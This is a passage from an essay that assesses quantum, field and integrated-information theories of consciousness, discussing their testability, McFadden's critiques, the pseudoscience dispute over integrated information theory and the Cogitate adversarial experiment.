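E = hf [ 1/(e^(hf/kT) − 1) + 1/2 ]

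where the 1/2 is the zero-point part. At 40 cycles per second and body temperature, the part due to heat is about 10¹¹, so it completely swamps the zero-point part. Only above about 7 trillion cycles per second is the zero-point part larger. Keppler therefore needs fast molecular vibrations, and an explanation of how they produce the much slower changes in experience. Researchers could look for coordinated vibrations of glutamate, and failing to find them would count against his theory. But they couldn't remove the zero-point field to see whether experience stopped, because it has no off switch.

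In 2006, McFadden pointed out that quantum theories are in a sense field theories, since physicists can describe any quantum system by a field, but he rejected them as physically untenable. One of his arguments is that a quantum state must be isolated from its surroundings to stay coherent, but a conscious mind constantly exchanges information with them. This counts against a state that stays coherent throughout an experience, but in Orch OR the exchange can happen between one superposition and the next. He also argues that when many atoms share one simple quantum state, they all carry the same information and can't encode a complex thought. That is true of the condensates he has in mind, but not of entangled states in general.

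McFadden's most useful argument is against Hameroff and Penrose's idea that superpositions spread between neurons through gap junctions. Mice bred without connexin-36, the main protein in those junctions, "showed no obvious behavioral abnormalities". Quantum theories need this kind of evidence, because it tests a specific part of the mechanism. It isn't decisive, since neurons have other connexins and a mouse can behave normally while its experience changes. Hameroff had also suggested that photons could carry the quantum state across membranes, which makes the gap junctions less necessary and the theory harder to refute. McFadden adds that the mice still had fast synchronized rhythms, which he thinks fields might sustain, but ordinary synapses could sustain them too.

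### The dispute over integrated information theory

Researchers have already argued about whether a theory with an untestable identity claim is scientific. According to integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, an experience is a certain structure of causes and effects within a physical system. A number called Φ (phi) measures the degree to which the system can't be reduced to its separate parts. A group of 124 researchers signed an open letter in 2023 that called the theory pseudoscience, and critics renewed the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. The theory's supporters objected strongly.

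*Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* describes one of the critics' main complaints, that the theory implies a grid of connected logic gates could be conscious even while it was doing nothing. That is hard to believe, but an implausible prediction can still be testable, and many true claims in physics once seemed absurd. The better complaint is that nobody knows how to check whether the grid has an experience.

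Scientists can't easily check Φ in a brain either. Calculating it involves comparing ways of dividing the system into parts, and n elements can be divided into two groups in

2^(n−1) − 1

ways. For the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, that is about 4 × 10⁹⁰. Researchers therefore test predictions about brain activity that Tononi and his colleagues derive with further assumptions.

The Cogitate Consortium tested integrated information theory against global neuronal workspace theory, which ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain, in a large experiment published in 2025. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and independent laboratories then recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images for different lengths of time. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchronization within the back of the cortex while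 an image was visible, but the teams didn't find it. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in frontal areas when an image disappeared, which was mostly absent. Some predictions of each theory were confirmed, such as activity at the back of the cortex that lasted as long as the image.

None of this tested whether experience is a structure of causes and effects. Tononi could blame the assumption that connects this structure with synchronization, and workspace theorists could blame their assumptions about when the broadcast occurs. But both sides had committed to predictions before seeing the data, so the failures made their theories, as stated, less likely to be true. The pseudoscience charge is too strong for a theory whose supporters make such commitments. It would be fair against someone who said only that consciousness arises from some quantum process or some field, and then accepted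 any result as compatible with that.

Kleiner and Hoel warn that protecting a theory's central claim doesn't solve the substitution problem, because every new prediction will also fail for some system that gives the same reports. This matters less in an experiment like Cogitate, where all the subjects are human and both sides accept their reports, than it does for a theory that has to apply to every possible machine.

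Field theorists could enter a similar contest now. Pockett could revise her layers to fit the monkey recordings, and a rival who attributes experience to feedback between neurons could predict when the revised pattern would appear without awareness. They could then agree on recordings from patients as they lost and regained consciousness under an anesthetic. For Orch OR, Hameroff and his critics would first have to agree on which measurable signal from a microtubule represents the superposition that is supposed to collapse, and the light experiments haven't provided such a signal.
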